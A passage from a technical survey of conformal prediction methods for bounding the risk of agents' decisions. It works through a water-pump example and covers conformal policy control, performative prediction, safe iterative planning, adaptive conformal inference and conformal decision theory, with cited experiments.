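| 5 or more | 50% | 1% |

The agent therefore picks a cap of 5/3. At that cap, a raised day has a weight of 2.5, and all the weights, including the new case's, add up to 1,000. The one real burst and the burst assumed for the new case as a precaution contribute 2.5 each, so the estimated risk is 5/1,000.

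To carry out the constrained policy, the agent can draw actions from the optimized policy and reject some of them. Here it accepts every proposal to stay at normal but only a third of those to raise, and draws again after each rejection. It then raises on exactly 25% of days. This procedure doesn't require the rescaling constant, which is useful when the actions are long texts or protein sequences, because there are too many of them to sum their probabilities.

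### The bound and its stability term

If the cap moves by a relative amount of at most ε on average when one case replaces another, then

> expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Only the policy has to change smoothly with β, and the cap ensures that it does. Raising β by 10% changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.1. The loss no longer has to be smooth in the control parameter, a property of the outside world that the agent could not check.

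The stability term can still be large when α is small. For example, suppose there is a single burst in a collection of 1,000 days, made up of 999 past days and the new one. If the burst falls on the new day, the past records contain none, and the agent picks a cap of 5 instead of 5/3. This has a probability of about 0.5%, but it changes the cap by 200%, so it adds about one percentage point to the bound. The bound is then about 1.5%, three times the target. The actual risk is about 0.5%, but a utility that needs a proven limit can rely only on the looser bound.

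### Experiments with constrained policies

Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on agents that choose which data to collect, using data sets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The agent began with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and collected ten more, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers made unusual records more likely to be labelled infeasible, so this preference led the agent towards violations. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% target. Prediction errors still fell, in some cases to lower levels than without any control. Infeasible records had noisier labels in this experiment, which may explain why avoiding them helped.

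In a harder test, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. The task imitates protein design, where many sequences can't be made. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 sequences produced by a genetic algorithm, and the researchers then trained the model further over 20 rounds. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share under control, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

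In another experiment, the task was to find the best point on a two-dimensional surface with unknown forbidden regions. The controlled agent stayed well below its 40% limit on violations, whereas a standard method exceeded that limit at all three settings tried. The controlled agent's solutions were about as good as the standard method's or better.

The results are encouraging for exploration, where a failure wastes one trial. But these experiments used limits of 20%, 40% and, for the best designs, more than 60%, so they provide little evidence about limits such as 0.5%, where a single incident can change the cap threefold.

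### What the method takes for granted

The first premise is that the safe policy really is safe. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since any baseline will do if the user accepts its risk and sets α accordingly. This is fair when α is 20%. When α is 0.5%, confirming with 95% confidence that the policy meets it would again take 598 independent days without a burst. A long record of safe operation could provide those days, but a new system has no such record.

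The environment must also stay the same. The weights correct for the agent's change in behaviour, but not for a change in the weather or for customers' reactions to the new policy. Like likelihood-ratio weights in general, they require the probability of each action under both policies. A language model can compute the probability of a text it writes, but a system that calls outside tools or searches for the best action may have no usable probabilities. An action that the safe policy never takes stays forbidden at every β, so the agent can only do more or less of what the safe policy already did. It can go further over several rounds by using each constrained policy as the starting point for the next.

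In practice, the weights are approximate, because exact ones soon take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues treat past cases as independent draws from a single mixture of all past policies. They also estimate the new case's largest weight from a sample of proposals, which may miss a rare action with a larger weight. The theorem covers only exact weights, so support for using the method with long-running agents comes from experiments.

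Like ordinary conformal prediction, conformal policy control limits risk only on average over situations and calibration samples. Seldonian algorithms are designed to give a guarantee that holds with high probability for the deployed policy. They typically need more data, and they can only approve or reject a policy, whereas conformal policy control can make an unsafe policy usable by restricting it.

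### The safe policy and the status quo

Both conformal policy control and the unanimity rule give the agent a fallback when the evidence is weak. The unanimity rule's fallback is an action, which the agent either takes or doesn't, while conformal policy control's is a policy, which the agent can depart from to varying degrees. In the pump example, the agent goes from raising the pumps on 10% of days to 25%, and more data showing no harm would let it raise them more often.

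In conformal policy control, no single model can rule out an action. The method is pessimistic in assuming that the new case incurs the worst loss, B. The weight on the new case limits the influence of this assumption, which usually shrinks as data accumulate, so the method avoids much of the paralysis that large model sets cause. However, a possible disaster absent from the data affects the decision only through B, so the designer has to set B high enough to include it.

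The two rules also protect against different things. Under the unanimity rule, if the true model is in the set, an agent that leaves the status quo does at least as well in expected utility as if it had stayed. Conformal policy control doesn't guarantee this. The pump agent may increase the burst rate from about 0.1% to 0.5% without any assurance that the extra raises are worth it, because the calibration uses only losses. Accounting for the benefits is up to whoever trained the optimized policy. The unanimity rule, however, doesn't limit how harmful the status quo may be, so an agent can keep following it while pipes burst every week, as long as one model in the set predicts that the alternative is worse.

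## When the world reacts to the agent

Likelihood-ratio weights and conformal policy control can't correct for the reactions of the water utility's customers. If people respond to higher pressure by using more water, the old records don't reflect that response. Performative shift is the general name for changes in the data caused by deploying a predictor or policy, including changes in how people respond.

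*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, draws a tube around it and plans a route that avoids the tube. The tube's radius comes from conformal calibration on earlier walks.

The size of the prediction set affects the car's plan, which changes how the pedestrian moves and therefore how large the set should be. With a large radius, the car stays far away, so the pedestrian walks on as predicted and the recorded errors are small. Those errors justify a smaller radius, but then the car passes closer, the pedestrian swerves, and the errors exceed the new radius.

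### Stability and sensitivity

Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this kind of feedback in 2020 as performative prediction. In their framework, D(f) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once predictor f is in use. Sampling from D(f) generally requires deploying f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that this framework has no memory, so deploying the same predictor always leads to the same distribution.

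A predictor f* is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(f*), the distribution of data that f* produces. Retraining on that data then gives f* again.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when a prediction set can have its promised coverage under D(f*), the distribution at which retraining settles. Their answer depends on how strongly the data respond to a change of predictor. The response is L-sensitive if, for all predictors f and g,

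> TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g),

where TV is the total variation distance.

Their lending example shows what L measures. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at or above a threshold. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ, because it provides cash or adds to existing debts. Moving the threshold affects only applicants with scores between the old and new thresholds. Let B be the maximum density of scores, so that an interval of width 0.01 contains at most a fraction 0.01 × B of the applicants. Then L = λB.

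If loans change the default probability by 0.2 and scores are spread evenly, B is 1 and L is 0.2. If the effect is the same but scores are bunched, so that an interval of 0.01 can hold 5% of applicants, B is 5 and L is 1. L therefore depends on both the causal effect of a loan and how many applicants a small change in the rule affects.

L also depends on the units. If the bank measured scores from 0 to 100, the same applicants with the same reactions would have an L one hundredth as large. So "L is below 1" means little without a specified measure of distance between predictors. In the proofs below, the predictor is a forecast probability and the distance is the difference between two forecasts.

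### Two towns that look alike

When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and a set that leaves out at least one outcome. Their proof compares two environments, which we can picture as towns where a utility publishes a forecast θ of the probability that water demand will surge that day, and residents react to it. In the first town, the actual probability is slightly higher than the forecast, at θ + ε, but is capped at 1 − ε. In the second, it is slightly lower, at θ − ε, but never falls below ε. Changing the forecast by 0.1 changes the actual probability by at most 0.1 in either town, so L is 1.

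Under squared loss, the best forecast is the actual probability. A forecast is therefore stable only if it equals the probability it brings about. This happens only at the cap in the first town and only at the floor in the second.

Suppose ε is 0.00001 and the utility observes 1,000 days while issuing any forecasts it likes. The surge probabilities in the two towns differ by at most 0.00002 each day, so the chance that the towns would produce different 1,000-day records is at most 2%. Yet at equilibrium, demand surges on 99.999% of days in the first town and 0.001% in the second.

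A set containing only "surge" meets a 90% target in the first town but is useless in the second, and the reverse holds for "no surge". A utility that can't tell the towns apart therefore has to include both outcomes. If the target applies only on average over calibration samples, the utility can leave one out, but in little more than a fifth of samples. More data don't help, because for any number of days there is a smaller ε that makes the towns just as hard to tell apart.

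The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every environment with a given L, but a particular environment with L above 1 may be harmless. The theorem also concerns only the equilibrium, which can take many rounds of retraining to reach. In the first town, each round of perfect retraining raises the forecast by 0.00001, so getting from 0.5 to the cap takes about 50,000 rounds. If a utility keeps one forecast instead of retraining, and calibrates on days under that forecast, it has ordinary coverage however large L is.

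*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate threshold for computing a stable predictor. It applies to ρ, the sensitivity multiplied by a ratio describing the loss function. This product doesn't depend on the predictor's units. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor. Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable one is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

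### The cost of feedback below the threshold

When L is below 1, coverage at equilibrium is possible, and the agent does not need to reach the equilibrium exactly. Suppose it deploys a predictor within a distance ε of f* and then calibrates on new cases collected under that predictor. The coverage transfer theorem of Mahrous and Di Pietro says that

> coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

Fresh calibration gives coverage of 1 − α under the deployed predictor. If that predictor is within ε of equilibrium, the distribution at equilibrium is at most Lε away in total variation, so coverage there is at least 1 − α − Lε. For example, with a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage at equilibrium is at least 88%.

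Getting that close takes the extra data because feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the probability of a surge is 0.05 + 0.9θ, so L is 0.9. The stable forecast is 0.5, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the constant were 0.06, the stable forecast would be 0.6, so a difference of 0.01 in the surge probability under every forecast shifts the equilibrium by 0.1.

In general, the factor is 1/(1 − L), so the utility must estimate the response that many times more precisely. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the number of cases must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that keeps its sets informative can improve on this rate in the worst case. One of their algorithms achieves this rate for well-behaved losses by retraining repeatedly, averaging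 the later predictors and calibrating on a fresh sample. Another needs fewer assumptions about the loss, but the number of cases it requires grows like 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 at L = 0.9.

In simulations with a 90% target, the number of cases needed to bring the miss rate within 2 percentage points of the permitted 10% rose with L. A line fitted to the results gives about 200 cases with no feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is smaller than the theoretical factor because part of the number needed doesn't depend on L. But if the permitted miss rate were 0.5%, an extra 2 points would make the actual rate five times the permitted one, and cutting that excess to 0.2 points takes about 100 times as many cases.

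They also ran an experiment on a public credit-scoring data set, with real applicants and simulated reactions. As the applicants became better at manipulating their features, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on the old data, fell well below the 90% target. The retraining algorithm's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of calibrating on fresh data. Calibrating on fresh data alone would have restored coverage for whichever predictor the lender had deployed, without any condition on L.

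### Changing the plan in safe steps

Mahrous and Di Pietro let the data depend on the predictor but not on the set built around it. This leaves out the main effect for a car that plans with its prediction sets. When data collected at one radius are used to justify a new radius, the car's plan changes, and nobody has yet observed how pedestrians behave under the new plan.

One response is to repeat the cycle until it converges. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), a vehicle drives, recalibrates on the new trajectories and drives again with the updated sets. The process converges if the sensitivity of the radius to changes in behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of behaviour to changes in the radius, is below 1. In simulations with two and three vehicles, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods. But each round's set has coverage only for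 the distribution that the previous set produced, so the guarantee applies once the process has converged.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want safety along the way. Their planner works in episodes:

1. Start with a radius r large enough to be safe whatever the car does.
2. Drive many times with the resulting plan, and calibrate on these drives to find q, the radius that this plan needed.
3. Choose the next radius r′ to cover q plus the most that the coming change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path.
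4. Plan with r′ and repeat from step 2.

The third step is circular, since the change of plan depends on r′. The explicit version of the method resolves this with a number κ, the furthest the pedestrian's path can move for each metre by which the radius changes. The next radius must then satisfy

> r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|,

and the smallest solution is

> r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

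In one case study, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 m, and calibration gave a q of 1.31 m. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. Reducing the radius by 4.18 m could increase the errors by at most 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 m, and the new radius equals q plus this maximum increase (1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82 m).

The radius can shrink at any κ, but it can grow safely only if κ is below 1. Otherwise, each extra metre of radius might add a metre or more to the pedestrian's deviation, and the radius would never become large enough to cover it.

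Under the theorem, a plan that respects the new radius is safe with probability at least 1 − α, except for a fraction δ of calibration samples. This guarantee applies to each episode separately. With δ = 0.05, the permitted failure rates over 20 episodes add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 plans are safe.

The proof of convergence needs the stronger condition that κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the distance to the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). That factor is 0.5 when κ is 0.2, and it reaches 1 when κ is 1/3.

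In the simulated car study, the target coverage was 90% and each episode had 1,000 drives. The radius shrank and settled at about 0.78, the route improved, and coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage of the pedestrian's path dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. Coverage also collapsed when they kept the initial calibration's radius of about 0.54.

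In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m by the fifth episode, even though a κ of 0.6 is too large for the convergence theorem to apply. The reward for progress rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions, but this was a weak test of safety because the rival methods had none either. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they hardly reacted to the change of plan.

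### Performative risk control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, apply the same caution to expected losses, the quantity that conformal risk control limits. Their method keeps the predictor fixed and adjusts only a threshold λ, where a higher λ is more cautious. It starts at a threshold that causes no loss at all. In each round, the user collects data under the current threshold and moves to the lowest λ for which

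> measured loss at λ + confidence width + τ × (current threshold − λ) ≤ α.

The confidence width accounts for sampling error, and the last term for the world's reaction to the change. Suppose the limit α is 0.05, the measured loss stays at 0.01 and the confidence width is 0.02. This leaves 0.02 for the reaction, so the threshold can fall by 0.01 if τ is 2, or by 0.02 if τ is 1. The procedure stops when its steps become too small.

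With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold deployed has an expected loss of at most α under the distribution it brings about. Unlike the planner's guarantee, this covers all rounds together. The final threshold's expected loss is also at most a chosen amount below α, so the threshold isn't needlessly conservative.

The theorem assumes that the loss is continuous and never rises as λ grows, and that the user knows a harmless starting threshold. It also assumes that changing λ by one unit shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ, on average, and that τ is at least γ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is typically unknown and suggest using domain knowledge to choose a high enough τ.

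γ has no limit comparable to the threshold at L = 1. A strong reaction requires a larger τ, so the algorithm takes smaller steps and more of them. This works because the method searches for a threshold that is safe on the data it produces and doesn't need a predictor that stays the same after retraining. If the sample is too small for the required number of steps, the algorithm stays at the harmless threshold.

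The main experiment used the same credit-scoring data as Mahrous and Di Pietro. The system automatically accepted applicants with a low estimated risk of serious payment problems and sent the rest to human reviewers. Applicants could lower their estimated risk by 0.3 if that was enough to get them accepted. The limit allowed at most 30% of all applicants to be accepted and then have serious payment problems, which is lax even for a sample in which half of all applicants had such problems. Because the researchers had written the reaction rule themselves, they were able to check that γ was at most 1.38. The final thresholds met the limit when τ was at least γ, and also at several smaller values of τ, including 0.5.

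### Where the bound comes from

L, κ and γ all limit how strongly the world responds, and we can't estimate any of them from calibration data collected under a single policy. If the utility has always kept the pumps at normal, its records are the same whether customers would ignore a higher pressure or double their water use. Even a few days at a raised setting, scattered over the year, would show only how the pipes behave at that setting, not what customers do once high pressure has become routine.

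Ordinary calibration remains distribution-free for a policy already in use. If the utility keeps its policy and prediction sets fixed, waits for customers to settle into new habits and then collects fresh cases, the rank argument still applies, without any limit on how customers respond. But the utility can collect those cases only after deployment. At a miss rate of 0.005, it would have to run the new policy for 199 days before it had a finite set, and a pipe may burst on any of those days. Guaranteeing safety before deployment requires assuming a limit on the response, so the guarantee holds only in worlds where the response stays within that limit.

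Choosing that limit brings back the problem of how large a model set should be. A utility that assumes a small L excludes towns where customers react strongly, just as dropping the 20% model excluded one kind of urn. If it assumes a very large L, it can hardly change anything. Conformal calibration handles uncertainty about outcomes under the current policy, but the designer still has to judge which reactions are plausible.

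The response may also have no finite bound of this kind. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of a weak, smooth response "patently false in practice". Their main example is a doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can move a patient across the cutoff, and treatment then changes the outcome abruptly. The lending example has a finite L only because the applicants' scores are spread out. If a tenth of them had exactly the same score, even a tiny move of the threshold past that score would cause a jump.

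Farina and Perdomo avoid the assumption by letting the institution choose at random among several predictors. They show that some mixture is always stable on the data it produces, and that finding one takes few deployments. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) had already shown that a wide class of learning algorithms reaches such mixtures, however the data respond to the predictor. But stability here means that no single predictor would have done better on average. It doesn't limit how often a prediction set misses or how much harm an action does.

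Experiments can provide evidence about the bound. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments and, if it is 1 or more, weakening the predictor's influence on decisions instead of collecting more data. A bank could lend at random to some applicants near its threshold to estimate λ, and it can read B from the scores it already has. The utility could keep the pressure high in a few districts for a whole season. These trials only show the response to the policies tried, but L has to hold for every pair of policies the agent might use.

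Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose trying a grid of radii and taking the steepest change in behaviour between any two. Under additional assumptions about how densely the grid covers the possibilities, this gives a valid bound with a stated probability, and the chance that it fails adds to the planner's δ. The alternative is a formula based on how strongly each step of the motion can affect the next. These effects compound, so an amplification of 10% per step grows to a factor of about 117 over 50 steps, which makes the margin far too large to use. To test the grid, however, someone must drive with the small radii before anyone knows that they are safe. A simulator or closed track removes the danger, but then the bound describes simulated pedestrians or volunteers.

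Domain knowledge can provide limits without risky trials, such as a pedestrian's top running speed or the most water a pipe can carry. The flow from an open tap rises roughly with the square root of the pressure, so 20% more pressure means about 10% more flow, although this relationship can't be used to predict how many more taps people will open.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) use an observable quantity, such as traffic density, to predict how the surroundings will behave. They train a generative model on data from different conditions, use it to produce synthetic calibration cases for the current conditions, and widen the sets to allow for its errors. This replaces a bound on the whole response with a bound on the generative model's error, which may be much smaller. To use this method for the pumps, the utility would need a measurement that tracks customers'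 habits, such as night-time water use, and data from enough towns or seasons to learn how peaks depend on that measurement.

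## Adjusting the set during operation

The utility could correct its prediction sets as results come in, instead of assuming a limit on how strongly customers react. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) showed that a simple correction brings the long-run miss rate to its target however the data behave. But the guarantee covers only the record as a whole, not the next case.

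### The working miss rate

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working miss rate αₜ, which changes after every case:

> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ),

where errorₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is a step size that the user picks. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next set, and a covered outcome raises it slightly. When the working rate is below 0, the set contains every outcome. When it is above 1, the set is empty.

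With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a covered outcome raises it by 0.005. Suppose for now that the utility learns the forecast error every day, whatever the agent did, and keeps using its 99 old errors to turn the working rate into a margin.

| Day | Working miss rate | Margin around the forecast | Forecast error | Result | Next working miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
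| 1 | 0.100 | 0.8 bar | 0.9 bar | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1.1 bar | 1.2 bar | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 1.4 bar | 0.5 bar | Covered | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.4 bar | 1.5 bar | Miss | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Every pressure | 2.0 bar | Covered | −0.025 |

With 99 errors, the margin stays infinite until the working rate rises back to 0.01. From day 5 to day 12, the set therefore contains every possible pressure, and the agent keeps the normal setting.

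### The long-run bound

Adding up the first T updates gives

> working rate after T cases = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses),

and therefore

> number of misses = αT + (α₁ − working rate after T cases)/γ.

The working rate can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the set contains everything and cannot miss, so the next step is upward. Above 1 the set is empty and must miss, so the next step is downward. Since each step is smaller than γ, the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Hence

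> |share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

In the example the right-hand side is 19/T, so after 1,000 days the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. The limit on excess misses is tighter because it depends only on how far the working rate can fall. The number of misses never exceeds 10% of the days by more than (0.1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 3.

This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even if the distribution changes daily, the agent's actions change the distribution, or an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the set.

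A smaller γ makes the sets steadier but slower to respond, and it loosens the bound. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices with γ = 0.005, a value that allows up to 21 excess misses with the same target. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed miss rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

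### The long run and the next case

Ordinary conformal prediction produces a set with at least a 90% chance of containing the next outcome. ACI's bound instead applies to the share of misses in a completed record, so it can hold however likely the next set is to miss, even if a miss is certain.

Suppose an adversary places the peak outside the set whenever the set leaves anything out. In the pump example, ACI then settles into a ten-day cycle in which the set contains every pressure for nine days, then is finite and misses the peak on the tenth. The miss rate is exactly 10%, yet every informative set is wrong. An agent that raises the pumps only when the set looks safe would rely on a wrong set every time.

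*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case in an arbitrary sequence unless its prediction set is always the whole space.

The difference also appears with well-behaved data. At a target of 0.005, ordinary conformal prediction with 99 past errors always returns every pressure. ACI does too at first, but each covered day raises the working rate until it reaches 0.01 and the set becomes finite. The chance of a miss on that day can be 1%, twice the target, and the average meets the target only because the earlier sets could not miss.

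### Meeting the target with useless sets

A method can meet its long-run coverage target without looking at any data. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for a 90% target by returning every outcome on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth. The miss rate is 10%, but the agent learns nothing about the pumps. Since an empty set passes a literal unanimity test, the agent would also raise the pumps every tenth day regardless of the forecast.

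Constant steps can produce such sets even when the data never change. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) studied a version of ACI that adjusts the margin directly. They proved that with a constant step and i.i.d. data, the coverage of the current set repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%, however long the method runs. If the steps shrink a little faster than 1/√t, the coverage of the current set converges to the target, provided the scores stabilize and have a suitable distribution. The long-run bound still holds for arbitrary data but tightens more slowly, and the smaller later steps make the method slow to respond to a sudden change. The user can enlarge the step again when a change seems likely.

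In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) traced the conflict between the two goals to random variation in the number of misses. Over 10,000 days, a set with exactly 90% coverage every day misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. ACI with γ = 0.05 permits at most 3 more or 19 fewer misses than that average, so it has to distort good sets to offset the random variation.

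Gui and colleagues consider methods that must keep the gap between the miss rate and α below κ/T^β on every sequence. A method can meet this limit and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction approaches ideal coverage on i.i.d. data if β is at most 1/2, but not if it is larger. Their method uses ordinary split conformal sets and departs from them only when needed to stay within the limit. The looser limit is worse for a cautious agent, because with β = 1/2 and κ = 1 it allows 100 excess misses in 10,000 days instead of 3.

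### Coverage in groups and recent windows

Bastani and colleagues rule out the trick by requiring the target coverage separately for each range of thresholds. The days with empty sets then form their own category, whose 0% coverage violates the requirement. Their method also guarantees coverage in groups that the user names in advance, which may overlap. In a category with n days, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The method picks its thresholds partly at random, and the adversary must commit to a distribution before seeing the draw.

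This could help the pump agent a good deal. If the groups are narrow ranges of the forecast, the group and the threshold together determine whether the top of the set is below 10 bar. Coverage in every such category implies coverage on the days the agent acts. But with 100 days in a category, the gap may still be around 10 percentage points.

Users may also want coverage to hold over recent weeks, since a good record in past years doesn't help them during a bad month. The argument for the long-run bound also shows that the miss rate over any m days is within (1 + 2γ)/(γm) of the target. With γ = 0.05 this margin is 22/m, which allows 25 misses in 30 days. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) likewise warns that such bounds may be uninformative for windows of fixed length.

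*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) runs many copies of the update, each on its own interval of time, and combines them. Over every interval of length k, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by an amount that grows no faster than √k, ignoring logarithmic factors. This loss measures how well the thresholds track the scores, so the result doesn't directly limit the misses in each interval. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) handles inputs that differ in difficulty by letting the sets depend on the features of the current case. It obtained narrower sets than existing methods while keeping long-run coverage.

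### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the prediction set and adjust the agent's caution directly. A number λ determines how bold the agent is, and after each decision the agent observes its loss ℓₜ, between 0 and 1. The update is

> λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. Losses above ε make the agent more cautious, and losses below it make the agent bolder.

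The theorem requires a safe level of λ. If λ stays at or below that level for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever happens. K can exceed 1 because a robot, for example, may need several steps to get out of the way. The average loss after t steps, for t of at least K, is then at most

> ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

As with ACI, the proof sums the updates to show that λ can't fall far below the safe level. A prediction set always has a safe option, which is to include everything, but with decisions, someone has to know that a safe option exists.

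In the main experiment, a simulated robot crossed a busy area in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains recorded pedestrian movements. The control variable set how strongly the robot's planner avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. A planner used for comparison steered around prediction sets calibrated with ACI.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Smallest distance to a person | Collision |
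|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids ACI sets, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 s | 0.08 to 0.80 m | Yes, all three |
| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2 to 17.4 s | 1.12 to 1.27 m | No |
| Always most cautious | Never | 2.27 m | No |

The controller was faster because it ignored forecasting errors about people who were not in the way. ACI widened its sets after any such error, which often left the robot no path. The test used only one scene with one start and one goal, and the pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot. Meeting the distance target on average also doesn't rule out a collision. The robot in the third row kept an average distance of 3.3 m, well above the target, and still hit someone.

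The theorem limits losses but does not guarantee useful decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) instead aims for a low total loss. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) bounds both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost, so severe violations count more.

### Irreversible harm

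Suppose the pump agent raises the setting whenever the forecast is at or below λ. λ starts at 8.5 bar, and forecasts of 7 bar or less are always safe. A burst has a loss of 1, and the utility permits bursts on 0.5% of days. With η = 1 bar, each day without a burst raises λ by 0.005 bar and each burst lowers it by 0.995 bar. The bound for the first year is 0.005 × 365 + 1.5 + 1 ≈ 4.3, so there can be at most four bursts.

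A utility can repair four burst pipes, but the bound would be worthless if the first burst flooded a hospital, because the correction comes only after the loss. The update also moves the agent towards that first loss, because λ keeps rising until a loss occurs, even on days when the agent does nothing. After 200 days without a loss, the agent accepts forecasts 1 bar closer to the limit. A designer can cap λ without weakening the bound, but has to justify the cap by other means.

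Starting below the safe level delays the first burst but doesn't prevent it. In ACI, the bound on excess misses is α₁/γ + 1, which is at least one for any nonnegative starting rate α₁. A smaller target doesn't remove that one miss. These methods therefore suit harms that are frequent, small and repairable, where people care about the average over many cases.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring in general. It assumes that an irreversible event takes no time and that its risk depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Under these assumptions, the only way to lower the risk is prevention, such as removing the dangerous action, rather than detecting trouble and then reacting. A compulsory delay before an irreversible action also counts as prevention because it gives someone time to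 stop the action.

### Outcomes the agent does not see

ACI requires feedback after every case on whether the set missed. When the agent keeps the normal setting, nobody observes the peak pressure that the raised setting would have produced. A set that contained every pressure certainly covered that peak, but there is no way to tell whether a set from 7.6 to 10.4 bar did.

The agent could update the working rate only on days when it raises the pumps. The sum in the proof then includes only those days, so the pressure can fall outside the set on at most 10% of them, plus three. This is a guarantee per action, but the agent can get stuck. If it had raised the pumps on each of the first four days in the ACI example, the set would contain every pressure from day 5 on. The agent would then never raise the pumps again, so the working rate would never recover.

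Conformal decision theory needs only the loss of the action the agent took. This avoids the missing data if staying at the normal setting has a known loss, but the utility must still observe that loss. If low pressure at the normal setting harms customers and nobody records it, every idle day counts as a success in the update. Slow damage, such as metal fatigue that appears years later, is observed too late to correct anything.

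Recent work requires less feedback. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026), an agent picks a few options, aiming for at least one success, and sees results only for those. An ACI update still meets the target success rate on any sequence, and on i.i.d. data the cost of the selections approaches the lowest achievable. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) analyses an agent that takes a random action with a small probability to collect missing outcomes. For the pumps, this means sometimes raising the setting on a day when the set indicates that it should not be raised.

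### Alarms for broken exchangeability

A utility that relies on ordinary conformal prediction can instead watch for signs that its data are not exchangeable, as the method assumes they are. A conformal martingale tracks the result of imaginary bets against exchangeability. Each new case gets a p-value from its rank among all the cases so far, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy gains on average.

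A simple bet, a special case of one that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for illustration, multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2(1 − p) after each p-value. The factor averages 1 under exchangeability. Unusually large forecast errors have small p-values, and eight days in a row with p = 0.1 turn 1 unit of wealth into 1.8⁸, or about 110. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian guardrail, gives

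> P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c under exchangeability.

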